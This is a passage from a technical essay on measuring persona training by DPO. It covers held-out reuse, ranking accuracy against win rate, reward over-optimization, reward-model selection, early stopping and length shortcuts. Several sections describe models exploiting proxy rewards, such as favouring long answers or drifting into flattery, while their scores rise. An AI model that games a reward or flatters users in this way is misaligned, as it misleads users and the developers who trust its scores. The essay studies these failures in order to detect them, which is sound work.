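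With so many replies, sampling error is small, and people can rewrite a constitution only a limited number of times. But the same judge model scores every round. If it tends to score long sentences as thoughtful even when they aren't, for instance, the developer may settle on wording that produces long sentences, and collecting more replies would not correct the error.

A small held-out split is more vulnerable to reuse. Suppose the developer in the opening example notices that several of the pairs the model got wrong involve praise for bad poems. The developer adds a line to the constitution about giving honest feedback on creative work, generates new training prompts about stories and songs, and retrains. The score rises. No held-out pair has entered the training data, but the held-out pairs have still shaped what the model learned. If the model often flattered creative work, its true accuracy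 has risen too, but if those few pairs were a quirk of the sample, most of the gain is confined to them. The developer can't tell from the score which happened, because they chose the revision to fix those pairs.

*Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), an open textbook, takes the strict view that a test set can never fully serve as one again once information from it has reached the modeller. It recommends keeping several test sets and demoting each one to a validation set after a round of use. Persona developers can do this more easily than most, since models write both responses in each pair and many of the prompts. They still need new starting prompts, because pairs generated from the old ones would belong to the same families as the existing pairs. Writing these prompts by hand takes most of the effort, and the writer should ideally be someone who hasn't read the old ones.

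## Whether ranking pairs correctly predicts what the model writes

Suppose the developer collects enough fresh pairs to be sure that the model's true accuracy is 90%. That accuracy measures how well the model ranks replies it is given, but users see replies it writes one token at a time, almost none of which will appear in any pair.

### Ranking two replies and writing a third

Two models can have the same score on a pair and write very differently. Imagine that a user shares a bad poem and that only three replies are possible. The chosen response is warm and candid, and the rejected one is candid but cold. The third reply is warm flattery, which appears nowhere in the data. The models give the replies these probabilities:

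| | Reference model | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and candid (chosen) | 20% | 60% | 6% |
| Candid but cold (rejected) | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Flattering (not in the data) | 50% | 30% | 93% |

In both trained models, the ratio of the chosen reply's probability to the rejected reply's is nine times what it was in the reference model. The two models therefore have the same reward margin, DPO loss, reward accuracy and ranking accuracy on this pair. But model 1 answers in character 60% of the time, while model 2 flatters the user 93% of the time.

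A KL penalty would barely separate the two models, because their divergences from the reference model are similar (0.40 and 0.47). Maiya and colleagues added a term to the standard DPO loss to keep the chosen response's probability high, and that term would favour model 1.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) give a general version of this argument in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. There are far more possible replies than pairs, so many different models can minimize the DPO loss on the same data, and some of them give high probability to replies outside it. In their simplest case there are three possible replies, and the data has two pairs that both compare the first reply with the second. The first is preferred in one pair and the second in the other. A model that splits its probability evenly between those two replies minimizes the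 loss, and so does a model that always writes the third. They also trained a small network on a single preference between two sequences of actions. DPO and two related methods all moved substantial probability to sequences that weren't in the data.

A language model produces all its replies with the same weights, so training that makes one warm and candid reply more likely usually makes similar replies more likely too. Preference training depends on this. But replies can be similar in tone, length, vocabulary or honesty, and a correct ranking doesn't show which of these similarities the model has learned. Researchers therefore have to test whether ranking accuracy predicts what the model writes.

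### How often tuned models rank pairs correctly

Chen and colleagues tested well-known 2024 chat models, including Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B IT and Zephyr 7B DPO, on samples of 1,000 examples from common preference datasets. Most of the models had a ranking accuracy below 60%, where guessing on an ordinary pair would give 50%. On one validation set, four tuned models scored between 40% and 42% when responses were ranked by total log-probability, and 53% or 54% when they were ranked by average log-probability per token. Length explains part of the difference, since chosen responses tend to be longer and longer responses tend to have lower total log-probability.

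To see how much better the models could have done, Chen and colleagues worked out what perfect training would achieve. Suppose that a share $\alpha$ of people prefer the chosen response, and that the reference model's log-probability for the rejected response is higher by $c$. After perfect training, the model's log-probability for the chosen response would exceed that for the rejected one by

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} - c.$$

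This can be negative, so even ideal training can leave a pair in the wrong order if people are divided and the reference model strongly favours the rejected response. In the worked pair from the first section, $c$ was 20 and $\beta$ was 0.1, so perfect training would correct the order only if more than 88% of people preferred the chosen response. The four models' ranking accuracy was 19 to 59 percentage points below the ideal, measured as the median over a range of $\beta$ values.

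Disagreement of this kind shouldn't limit a persona developer whose pipeline always labels the teacher's reply as chosen. $\alpha$ is then effectively 1, and perfect training would rank every training pair correctly, though actual training stops well before that.

Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and tracked how they ranked 1,000 training pairs. When Pythia's validation loss was at its lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs the model had originally ranked wrongly. Training had mostly widened the margins on pairs the model already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the validation loss had begun to rise.

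The loss threshold from the first section explains why. The reward margin equals $\beta(m + c)$, where $m$ is the trained model's log-probability for the chosen response minus that for the rejected one. Until the model ranks the pair correctly, $m$ is negative and the margin stays below $\beta c$. A larger gap $c$ therefore requires a lower loss to correct the ranking. With $\beta = 0.1$, a gap of 5 requires a loss of 0.474, the worked pair's gap of 20 requires 0.127, and a gap of 50 requires 0.007. The pairs hardest to correct also tended to be much longer than the easy ones.

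These results describe older models and are now mainly of historical interest, but the threshold applies to any DPO run. A persona model with a reward accuracy of 90% may therefore have a much lower ranking accuracy. That wouldn't necessarily make it a bad writer, since Llama 2 7B Chat was a capable assistant for its time with a ranking accuracy of 40% on the validation set above.

### Accuracy and win rate during training

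Chen and colleagues then compared ranking accuracy with what the model wrote. At several points during Pythia's training, they generated responses to 500 prompts from the training data and used GPT-4's judgments to calculate a win rate. At first, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. As the model's weights moved farther from the reference model's, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. The loss on test pairs was still falling then, so a developer watching only the loss would have missed the drop in win rate.

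A second experiment tried nine settings for how strongly the reference model influenced the loss. The two measures again rose together when that influence was strong. Chen and colleagues suspect that increasing the margins too much damages the general writing ability a model gains in pretraining. The experiment used one dataset, with prompts from the training data.

The decline is an example of over-optimization, in which training toward an imperfect measure of quality first improves the real thing and then harms it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied it under controlled conditions. A large "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The team trained smaller proxy reward models on 90% of those labels and then optimized a language model against each proxy. The proxy's score kept climbing,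 but the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{init}})},$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{init}}$ is the model before optimization and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the set-up. The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. Larger proxies and more preference data allowed more improvement before the fall.

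Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO also has this problem, even though it has no separate proxy to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. For each combination of model size and method, they tried seven values of $\beta$, which controls how freely the model can move away from the reference model (its "KL budget"). GPT-4 judged the models' summaries against human-written ones.

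Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, and Gao and colleagues' curve fitted them well. With large KL budgets, models often wrote their best summaries after only a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse. The smallest model began to decline almost immediately. IPO, which trains toward a fixed margin instead of rewarding ever larger ones, was less prone to this decline. Similar trends appeared with a Gemma 2 model and with Anthropic's dialogue data.

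Rafailov and colleagues also compared win rate with reward accuracy, the metric in the opening example. They found little or no correlation for DPO and SLiC. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models both fitted the pairs better and wrote better summaries. Among IPO models of the same size, reward accuracy had no discernible relationship with win rate. Training loss did not predict win rate any better. The correlation across IPO models therefore doesn't help a developer choose between versions of one model, because those versions are all the same size.

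The experiment also suggests that a high score can hide a reliance on simple features such as length. Rafailov and colleagues measured how well the length of a response predicted its implicit reward. Length explained more of the variation in smaller models and under tighter KL budgets, so they suggested that models with limited capacity rely more on simple features. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, but the models still over-optimized, so length wasn't the only problem.

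### Separate reward models

A DPO model both ranks the pairs and writes the replies. In RLHF, a reward model ranks the pairs and a language model trained against it writes the replies, so researchers can vary the reward model's accuracy and observe what the language model writes.

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) made ten reward models of differing accuracy by flipping different shares of their training labels. They treated each model in turn as the true standard for the other nine, which gave 90 comparisons. They then optimized Llama 3 8B Instruct in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes several responses and the reward model picks one. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, changes the language model's weights to earn a higher reward.

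Wen and colleagues found that more accurate reward models generally produced better results. The rank correlation between accuracy and the quality of the results was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, where 1 would mean identical orderings. But reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different results. The PPO correlation weakened as they reworded more of the prompts used to measure accuracy, so even a modest mismatch between test prompts and later use made accuracy less informative. Collecting five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation slightly, from 0.64 to 0.67.

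In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on choosing the best of four responses, so guessing would score 25%. They then used 17 of these reward models to train the same language model with PPO and averaged its scores on nine tasks. The language model scored 54.1 before this training.

| Reward models | Score on RewardBench 2 | Language model's score after PPO |
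|---|---|---|
| Eight that matched the language model and its training prompts | 55.5–68.5 | 59.5–60.7 |
| A ninth that also matched | 49.8 | 60.2 |
| Three weak ones that matched | 6.1–41.4 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Five with a different base model or different training prompts | 65.8–72.6 | 54.5–58.5 |

The eight good reward models differed in accuracy by up to 13 points, but the language models trained with them differed by barely one point. The lowest scorer of the eight produced the best language model. The mismatched reward models included the highest scorers overall but produced worse language models, one of which improved by only 0.4 points during training. Accuracy predicted best-of-n performance much better, with a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models. Malik and colleagues conclude that a good accuracy score is necessary for successful RLHF but doesn't guarantee it.

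Best-of-n is more predictable than PPO or DPO because it only selects among responses the original model writes. PPO and DPO change the model, which can then write responses unlike any in the pairs. Persona training also changes the model, so it is closer to PPO and DPO and less predictable than best-of-n.

Tests on newer models show the same weakness. *R-Align* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B separately with two reward models that had comparable scores on three standard benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but in one of them performance collapsed on general, science, coding and instruction-following tasks. *R-Align* proposes checking the reasons a reward model gives as well as the response it picks.

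Large differences in accuracy can also have almost no effect. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (2025) studied reward models of individual users' preferences, which are closer to persona data than general helpfulness ratings are. The reward models guided a language model as it wrote, without changing its weights. Methods whose reward accuracy differed by 20 points led to nearly identical accuracy in the guided model, and the rank correlation between the two accuracies was only 0.08 to 0.31. The guided model's accuracy also measures ranking, so accuracy can fail to carry over even from one ranking task to another. On a benchmark that used real users' written responses as the standard, methods with very different accuracies wrote about equally well.

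A model can also write well and rank badly. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) compared offline training, which uses a fixed set of pairs, as DPO usually does, with online training, in which the model keeps generating new responses for comparison. Offline models classified 60% to 70% of the pairs correctly, clearly more than online models did. Across all the methods, models that classified better tended to write worse. Online training makes promising new responses more likely, which needn't improve how the model ranks old ones.

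*RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of diverse preferences, likewise found that a separate reward model ranked responses better than Tulu 3 8B DPO, which was built on the same Llama 3.1 base. Malik and colleagues had found that Tulu 3 8B DPO performed about as well on their nine tasks as their best PPO-trained models.

Some recent evidence is more favourable. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that accuracy on its personalized pairs correlates considerably better with best-of-n and PPO results than accuracy on other benchmarks does, so how well a score predicts writing depends partly on how carefully the pairs are built. In *Thomson*, reward accuracy and margins rose during DPO, and the final checkpoint earned more reward than the starting model on held-out tasks, in every task group and for every number of attempts. This is good evidence that the training worked, but because it compares only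 the starting model and the final checkpoint, it doesn't show that the checkpoint with the highest accuracy wrote best.

### The argument for win rate

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that these mismatches follow from the definition of accuracy. They propose two conditions for any measure of a model trained on preferences. If the model always writes one response and its rival always writes another, the measure should go up when people are more likely to prefer the model's response. The measure should also weight each response by how often the model writes it, and treat prompts and rival responses in the same way. They prove that the only measures meeting both conditions have the form

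$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_0}\Big[h\big(P(y\succ y_0\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

where $y$ is a response from the model, $y_0$ is a response from a chosen rival, and $h$ is any strictly increasing function. When $h$ leaves the probability unchanged, this is the ordinary win rate.

Reward accuracy and ranking accuracy fail the second condition because they give equal weight to every pair in the dataset, including pairs of responses that the model would almost never write. In the bad-poem example, suppose the rival always gives the cold reply, and a judge prefers the warm and candid reply to the cold one and the cold one to flattery. If ties count as half a win, model 1 has a win rate of 65% and model 2 has a win rate of 6.5%, although their accuracy is the same.

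The DPO loss has the same defect. It can fall because the model ranks a pair better, even as the model writes more bad responses that the data don't cover. Zhang and Ranganath show that fresh samples from the model would fix the weighting, but a lower loss still wouldn't guarantee a higher win rate. They recommend choosing DPO checkpoints by win rate.

Their proof is about how to measure a model and doesn't show that training directly for win rate works best. In their experiments, RLHF, which optimizes a form of win rate, improved models less than the theory predicted. Success depended more on how well the optimization went than on the exact objective.

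The proof also assumes that the preferences are worth measuring against. In a teacher–student pipeline, the label records only which model wrote each reply, so a win rate computed directly from those labels would reward sounding like the teacher. A persona developer therefore has to supply a judge that evaluates replies against the intended character. The result depends on the quality of that judge's evaluations and covers only the test prompts.

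### What follows for a persona

None of these studies directly compares held-out accuracy with how well a model writes in a trained persona. Chen and colleagues used general preference data, Rafailov and colleagues mainly used summarization, and the work on reward models covers general tasks or individual users' tastes. The findings are reasons for caution, but a developer can't use them to calculate what share of replies will be in character when held-out accuracy is 90%.

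The evidence for using ranking accuracy as a guide is strongest while the model is still close to the reference model, where Chen and colleagues saw accuracy and win rate rise together. But a persona developer wants to change the model's default behaviour, which may require moving further from the reference. The point where the two measures stopped rising together in these experiments also varied with model size, loss function and $\beta$. A developer can estimate the KL divergence by generating replies and comparing their probabilities under the two models, but there is no published threshold for how much divergence is too much for a persona.

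A very low score is also informative, at least for a reward model. Among the reward models in *RewardBench 2* that matched the language model, the weakest gave the worst results. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) found the same when training models to handle private information. Untrained reward models performed near chance on 200 held-out comparisons, and using one of them for reinforcement learning made the language model worse. But the score applied only to the way the team had tested the reward model. When the same model could read human annotations for each prompt, it became the team's strongest source of reward.

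For DPO, a held-out reward accuracy near 50% would mean that training had not consistently moved the model toward the chosen responses on new pairs, which would be a reason to suspect that the persona hasn't taken hold. A low *ranking* accuracy is much weaker evidence of failure, since the reference model may have strongly favoured the rejected responses before training.

Persona scores are rarely near 50%, though. The small replication described in the first section averaged 95.5% on its training pairs, probably because a strong persona is easy to tell from a model's usual voice. If persona training resembles the PPO results in *RewardBench 2*, differences between high scores will predict little about what the model writes. A developer who chooses a checkpoint at 93% over one at 90% may be relying on a difference that doesn't affect users, even if it isn't due to chance.

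Persona training may fare better than these results suggest, because the judges in Chen and colleagues' and Rafailov and colleagues' experiments assessed overall quality, and a model's replies can get worse while staying in character. An over-trained sarcastic assistant, for example, might become repetitive or confused but remain sarcastic. A falling win rate on general quality therefore wouldn't show that the persona had faded. A developer needs to judge separately whether each reply is in character and whether it is good.

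The missing comparison would take little compute. A developer could save twenty checkpoints from runs with different values of $\beta$, have each one answer the same hundred held-out prompts, and ask a judge both questions about all 2,000 replies. Plotting the judge's answers against reward accuracy and KL divergence would show whether the three rise together and where they stop doing so. If accuracy closely matched the judge's answers, the developer could rely on it for later runs of the same pipeline, as long as their KL divergence stayed within the range tested.

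## What early stopping does and what it assumes

A DPO run produces a series of checkpoints, and the developer has to choose which one to keep. Developers usually use early stopping, which means ending training when a held-out measure stops improving or going back to the checkpoint where it was best. Early stopping is meant to prevent overfitting, so a developer who chose the 90% checkpoint this way might feel more confident that the persona will generalize. How much more confident they should be depends on which errors early stopping prevents.

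### Why stopping early limits overfitting

Early stopping is a form of regularization, the general name for methods that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely. The simplest case to work through is gradient descent on a quadratic loss, as in linear regression. With suitable coordinates, each direction in which the model can change contributes separately to the loss:

$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \lambda_j\,(w_j - w_j^*)^2.$$

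Here $w_j$ is the model's current weight in direction $j$, $w_j^*$ is the weight that best fits the training data, and $\lambda_j$ is how steeply the loss rises as $w_j$ moves away from $w_j^*$. In linear regression, $\lambda_j$ is large when the training examples vary a lot in direction $j$ and small when only a few of them vary in it.

One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ subtracts $\eta\lambda_j(w_j - w_j^*)$ from the weight, which multiplies the remaining distance by $1-\eta\lambda_j$. If the weights start at zero, then after $t$ steps

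$$w_j^{(t)} = \big[\,1-(1-\eta\lambda_j)^t\,\big]\,w_j^*.$$

The bracket is the share of direction $j$ that the model has learned. With $\eta = 0.5$, the model learns 99.9% of a direction with $\lambda = 1$ in ten steps, but only 4.9% of a direction with $\lambda = 0.01$. After 200 steps, it has learned 63% of the second direction.

Ridge regression, an older form of regularization, has a similar effect. It adds a penalty of $\tfrac{\kappa}{2}\sum_j w_j^2$ to the loss, and its solution keeps a share $\lambda_j/(\lambda_j+\kappa)$ of each direction. Setting $\kappa = 1/(\eta t)$ gives roughly the same pattern as stopping after $t$ steps:

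| | Stop after 10 steps | Ridge, κ = 0.2 | Stop after 200 steps | Ridge, κ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction with λ = 1 | 99.9% | 83% | 100% | 99% |
| Direction with λ = 0.01 | 4.9% | 4.8% | 63% | 50% |

*Early stopping and polynomial smoothing in regression with reproducing kernels* (Averyanov and Celisse, 2020) cites a proof that, with this matching in linear regression, gradient descent's error can't be much higher than ridge regression's. The paper traces early stopping to the 1970s, when people used it to solve unstable matrix problems. Neural network researchers took it up in the 1990s.

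Both methods help because the best-fitting weights contain noise. With $n$ examples and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the noise in $w_j^*$ has variance $\sigma^2/(n\lambda_j)$, so it is largest in the directions where the data vary least. Stopping early leaves most of that noise unlearned, along with any real signal in the same directions.

For a persona, the direction with $\lambda = 1$ could be a style cue, such as a friendly opening phrase that separates the chosen response from the rejected one in every pair. The direction with $\lambda = 0.01$ could be a trait that is relevant in only about one pair in a hundred, such as candour about a serious mistake. After ten steps, the model would have learned the phrase but almost none of the candour. This is only an analogy from linear models. A language model is not linear, the DPO loss is not quadratic, and a pretrained model may need very few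 examples to show a trait it can already simulate.

Something similar can happen in real DPO runs, though. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) followed a model trained on Anthropic's dialogue data for two epochs (passes through the data). Within a tenth of an epoch, its answers were almost twice as long as the starting model's, and its win rate had peaked. After that, length and KL divergence kept rising but the win rate didn't. The paper hypothesizes that the model quickly exploited the judge's bias toward long answers and failed to learn more complex features of the data. When the loss included a correction for length, the model improved steadily throughout training and ended with a higher win rate. The best stopping point therefore depended on which cue the loss let the model learn first.

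### Rules for deciding when to stop

It is possible in principle to find a good stopping point without any held-out data. Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2013), in *Early stopping and non-parametric regression*, studied gradient descent on a problem in which each observation is an unknown function of the input plus noise. Their rule adds up the step sizes so far, $\eta_t$, and stops just before the first step at which

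$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min(1,\ \eta_t\hat\lambda_i) \;>\; \frac{1}{4e^2\,\eta_t}.$$

The $\hat\lambda_i$ play the same role as $\lambda_j$ above, and we can compute them from the inputs alone. The sum is roughly the number of directions the model has learned, so the left side estimates the error from fitting noise, which grows during training. The right side is proportional to a bound on the error from what the model hasn't learned yet, which shrinks. Training stops when the left side exceeds the right.

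Raskutti and colleagues proved that, for several standard families of functions, their stopping rule with high probability gives an error within a constant factor of the best that any method can guarantee. In simulations with up to 300 examples, the rule did better than one that held out half the data once there were more than 50 examples. The main drawback of holding out data is that the model can't train on it, which matters for a developer with a few hundred pairs.

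The proof makes strong assumptions: the loss is squared error, the observations are independent, the developer knows or can estimate the amount of noise, and the unknown function belongs to a known family of smooth functions. Averyanov and Celisse add that the rule requires a tight bound on the function's size within that family, which is rarely available in practice. A developer running DPO on a language model can't check most of these conditions. Raskutti and colleagues acknowledge that relying on held-out data may be safer when the assumed family is wrong.

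Practitioners therefore usually stop on a validation score. The difficulty is that real validation curves are jagged. Prechelt, in *Early Stopping*, shows one with 16 local minima before severe overfitting sets in, with the best of them at epoch 205. Stopping soon after the first deep minimum, at epoch 45, would have given a validation error about 1% higher. Prechelt compared three kinds of rule:

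- Stop when the validation error exceeds its lowest value so far by a set percentage.
- Stop when that percentage is large relative to how fast the training error is still falling.
- Stop when the validation error has risen over several successive five-epoch periods.

In every case the developer keeps the checkpoint with the lowest validation error seen before the stop. Across 1,296 training runs on 12 problems, no kind of rule had a large advantage. More patient rules lowered the test error by about 4% but took roughly four times as long. The networks in these runs were tiny by current standards, but the extra training time is worthwhile for a persona developer, because a run on a few hundred pairs is short.

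Early stopping matters more for small datasets. Amari, Murata and colleagues showed in *Statistical Theory of Overtraining* that with very many examples, the gain from early stopping is small even when training stops at the best time.

### Which conversations the guarantee covers

Raskutti and colleagues' guarantee applies to the average error on new inputs from the same distribution as the training data. Validation-based rules make the same assumption, since validation error is an unbiased estimate of later performance only if the validation data are representative. One of Prechelt's datasets violated this assumption because its examples were split by date rather than at random. On the problem that included this dataset, all the rules based on a percentage rise did badly, but the slower rules of the other two kinds did not.

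In the linear example, suppose the best weight is 1 for both the style cue and the trait, and ignore noise. The loss weights the squared error in each direction by its $\lambda$, so at the start the cue contributes a hundred times as much to the loss as the trait does. After ten steps the loss has fallen by 99%, even though the model has learned less than a twentieth of the trait. Another 190 steps would reduce the loss by less than 1% of its starting value. Held-out pairs from the same source have the same weighting, so the held-out loss curve has almost flattened too, and the developer has little reason to continue training.

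Now suppose that users' conversations call for the trait much more often, which raises its $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 0.5.

| Share of the initial loss that remains | After 10 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| On held-out pairs | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| In users' conversations | 30% | 4.5% |

The extra training that looked pointless on the held-out pairs removes most of the remaining error in users' conversations. But if the trait appears in only five of 500 pairs, the model may be learning the quirks of those five, in which case adding pairs about the trait would help more than training longer. The held-out loss can't show whether this is happening, because the trait has so little weight in it.

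### Ranking checkpoints and ending a run

A measure that suits choosing among saved checkpoints may not suit deciding when to end a run. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, trained small networks on 26 tabular datasets and a larger network on two image datasets, all for the full number of epochs. They then compared two ways of using a validation measure. Post-hoc selection picks the best checkpoint from the whole run. Patience-based stopping ends the run after 20 epochs without improvement and picks the best checkpoint up to then.

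For each choice, the team measured how far test performance fell below that of the best checkpoint in the full run. The table gives the 95th percentile of this gap (only one run in twenty had a larger one) for tabular networks trained with cross-entropy, the standard classification loss. Macro-F1 is an accuracy-like measure that gives every class equal weight.

| What the developer cares about | Validation measure | Post-hoc selection | Patience-based stopping |
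|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Accuracy | 10.4% | 19.8% |
| Accuracy | Cross-entropy | 12.5% | 17.1% |
| Macro-F1 | Macro-F1 | 17.1% | 43.4% |
| Macro-F1 | Cross-entropy | 31.2% | 33.5% |

The target metric was better for choosing among all the checkpoints, but cross-entropy was better for deciding when to stop training. This didn't hold for image networks trained with cross-entropy, where accuracy was much better than cross-entropy for both tasks. No measure was best in every case. Apicella and colleagues didn't test language models or datasets with fewer than 1,000 examples, so their percentages don't transfer to persona training, but the distinction between choosing a checkpoint and deciding when to stop still applies.

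Reward accuracy is likely to be a poor signal for when to stop training on a small split, because it moves in steps, which are 2 points each with 50 held-out pairs. If the model's true accuracy rises by half a point between checks, the expected gain is a quarter of a pair, so several checks in a row can easily show no improvement. A patience rule that counts ties as failures would then end training while the model was still improving. Choosing a checkpoint after the full run avoids this, but many checkpoints may tie for the highest accuracy, and the choice would then depend on an arbitrary rule such as "keep the earliest".

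Accuracy can also reach its ceiling long before the model stops changing. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model reached 98.5% accuracy on validation pairs after 14% of one epoch. In 88% of the paper's pairs, the presence or absence of a block of reasoning alone distinguished the two responses. Accuracy could then rise by at most 1.5 points over the rest of the epoch, whatever else the model learned. The same could easily happen to a persona developer whose chosen responses all come from a different model.

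### Stopping DPO by its loss

Unlike accuracy, the DPO loss keeps changing as margins grow, so it doesn't saturate, but stopping early based on it can still select the wrong checkpoint. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, trained models with 7 to 34 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. After each epoch, a judge model compared the trained model's responses to 805 prompts with those of the starting model. DPO's win rate rose for the first few epochs and then dropped sharply.

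An appendix compares the checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss to the one with the highest win rate. The lowest-loss checkpoint was worse, and higher losses were associated with better win rates. Most likely, the loss reached its minimum and began to rise while the model's writing was still improving, so stopping at the minimum would have been too early.

A few badly ranked pairs can produce this pattern. Suppose that at one checkpoint 45 of 50 held-out pairs have a reward margin of +1 and the other five have a margin of −1, which gives an average loss of 0.41. Later the 45 margins have grown to +3 and the five have fallen to −5. The average loss has risen to 0.54, even though accuracy is still 90% and nine pairs out of ten have improved. The five bad pairs account for 92% of the loss. If they are mislabelled or unusual, the rising loss is a poor reason to stop training.

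Loss-based stopping can also come too late. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, described in the previous section, the win rate fell while the loss on test pairs was still improving. Zhang and Ranganath think the weak link between loss and win rate explains why it can help to stop DPO very early, for instance after one epoch, even when the loss shows no sign of overfitting. Keeping the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss can therefore mean stopping too early or too late, and the loss curve alone doesn't show which.

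There may be no single right time to stop for all the pairs in a dataset. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) analyses DPO on a very simple model that treats a response as an unordered collection of words. In this model, training moves probability away from the chosen response and toward sequences made only of the words that most distinguish it from the rejected one. Early stopping therefore involves a trade-off between this failure on some pairs and undertraining on others whose responses are more distinct. The same trade-off might arise in a persona dataset that mixes lightly edited responses with complete rewrites.

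The loss is no more reliable for choosing between runs with different settings. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of five sizes with many combinations of learning rate and $\beta$. They scored each combination by its regret, which is 0 for the best combination on a group of benchmarks and 1 for the worst. Choosing the combination with the lowest validation loss gave an average regret of 0.62 on chat benchmarks, and for the smallest model that combination was the worst. This is partly because the loss depends directly on $\beta$. But even among runs with the same $\beta$, the rank correlation between low loss and good overall benchmark results ranged from −0.67 to 0.67 across model sizes.

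### Monitoring what the model writes

Besides loss and accuracy, the training log already records another warning sign, the implicit reward of the chosen responses. A negative value means that these responses have become less likely, which can happen even when the reward margin is wide. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compared 16 DPO configurations for agents that handle customer-service tasks, and found that the sign of this reward was a better guide to which checkpoint to keep than accuracy or the reward margin.

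For a persona, this sign is a reason to look more closely, but it is not conclusive, because the lost probability may have gone to other replies that are also in character. The developer has to read or score new replies to find out.

The comparison proposed at the end of the previous section can also help monitor training. Saved checkpoints answer the same prompts, and a judge model scores each reply for the trait and for general quality. Scores from 1 to 10 show gradual change better than yes-or-no judgments.

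Timings reported by Barla and colleagues suggest that monitoring the quality of a model's responses during training only takes extra computing time, although they write that it is impossible. One epoch of training for their 8-billion-parameter model took 3.6 hours. Generating and judging 805 responses took about half an hour on one of their faster processors with their own method, which generates text more slowly than ordinary DPO. Mahadik and colleagues, who ran eleven benchmarks with two judges and tested intermediate checkpoints, spent about 29% of their total computing time on evaluation.

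Checking takes up a larger share of the time with a small persona dataset. UltraFeedback has about 60,000 pairs, so at the same speed one pass through 500 pairs would take about two minutes, while generating and judging 100 replies would take about four. Checking ten checkpoints would take longer than the training, but still less than an hour. With runs this short, the developer has little reason to stop early and can instead train past the expected best point, score all the checkpoints afterwards and keep the best.

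Mahadik and colleagues' results support dropping weak configurations early when there are many to compare. After about 30% of training, the ranking of configurations on all eleven benchmarks already correlated with the final ranking at 0.63 to 0.90, depending on model size.

Scores for sampled replies vary by chance, as reward accuracy does. With 100 replies per checkpoint, the scores will often be too close to distinguish neighbouring checkpoints. The developer also needs a second set of prompts to measure the checkpoint they keep. The judge's preference for certain styles can also affect which checkpoint is chosen.

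In return, scoring replies gives the developer more freedom in what to test. It requires only a prompt and a judge, whereas a held-out pair requires a chosen and a rejected response, which usually come from the same pipeline as the training data. The prompts can therefore include angry users, long contracts and coding tasks. Early stopping then selects the checkpoint that scores best on the conversations the developer cares about, or at least on the ones they thought to include.

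Even with a perfect judge, early stopping can only choose among the checkpoints a run produced. If the teacher's stock phrases were enough to tell every chosen response from its rejected partner, the model may never have needed to learn candour, and the best checkpoint would be the one that happened to learn the most candour.

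## What a small preference set teaches a model

A model can rank persona pairs correctly by using any difference that appears often enough between the chosen and rejected responses. The developer hopes it will use the persona's traits. But when one model wrote all the chosen responses and another wrote all the rejected ones, the responses also differ in length, vocabulary and formatting. The model can use any of these as a shortcut cue, a surface feature that separates chosen from rejected responses without relying on the traits.

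### A length rule that scores 92%

Suppose the developer has 100 held-out pairs about candour, and the chosen response is longer in 92 of them because the teacher explains its criticisms. A model that has learned only to favour longer responses ranks 92% of these pairs correctly, the same score as a model that ignores length and recognizes candour 92% of the time.

A developer can tell the two models apart with matched pairs, in which a single model writes both responses at the same length but only one response has the trait. For example, when a user shares a business plan with a fatal flaw, one reply points out the flaw and the other praises the plan, both in 80 words. The developer can also reverse the length cue by making the candid reply the shorter one.

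| What the model has learned | Original pairs | Matched pairs | Pairs with the cue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| To favour length | 92% | 50% | 0% |
| To favour length, and candour only if lengths are equal | 92% | 92% | 0% |
| To favour candour at any length | 92% | 92% | 92% |

Testing with matched pairs alone would not identify the model in the middle row, which would still prefer long flattery to a short honest answer. Fifty matched pairs are enough to distinguish the top row from the bottom one, since their 95% Wilson intervals (37% to 63% and 81% to 97%) do not overlap.

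A developer can make matched pairs by editing replies to add or remove the trait. The edits need to go in both directions, because if the candid reply is always the edited one, the model can use traces of editing as a new cue. In *Thomson*, for instance, the expert edits always produced the chosen response.

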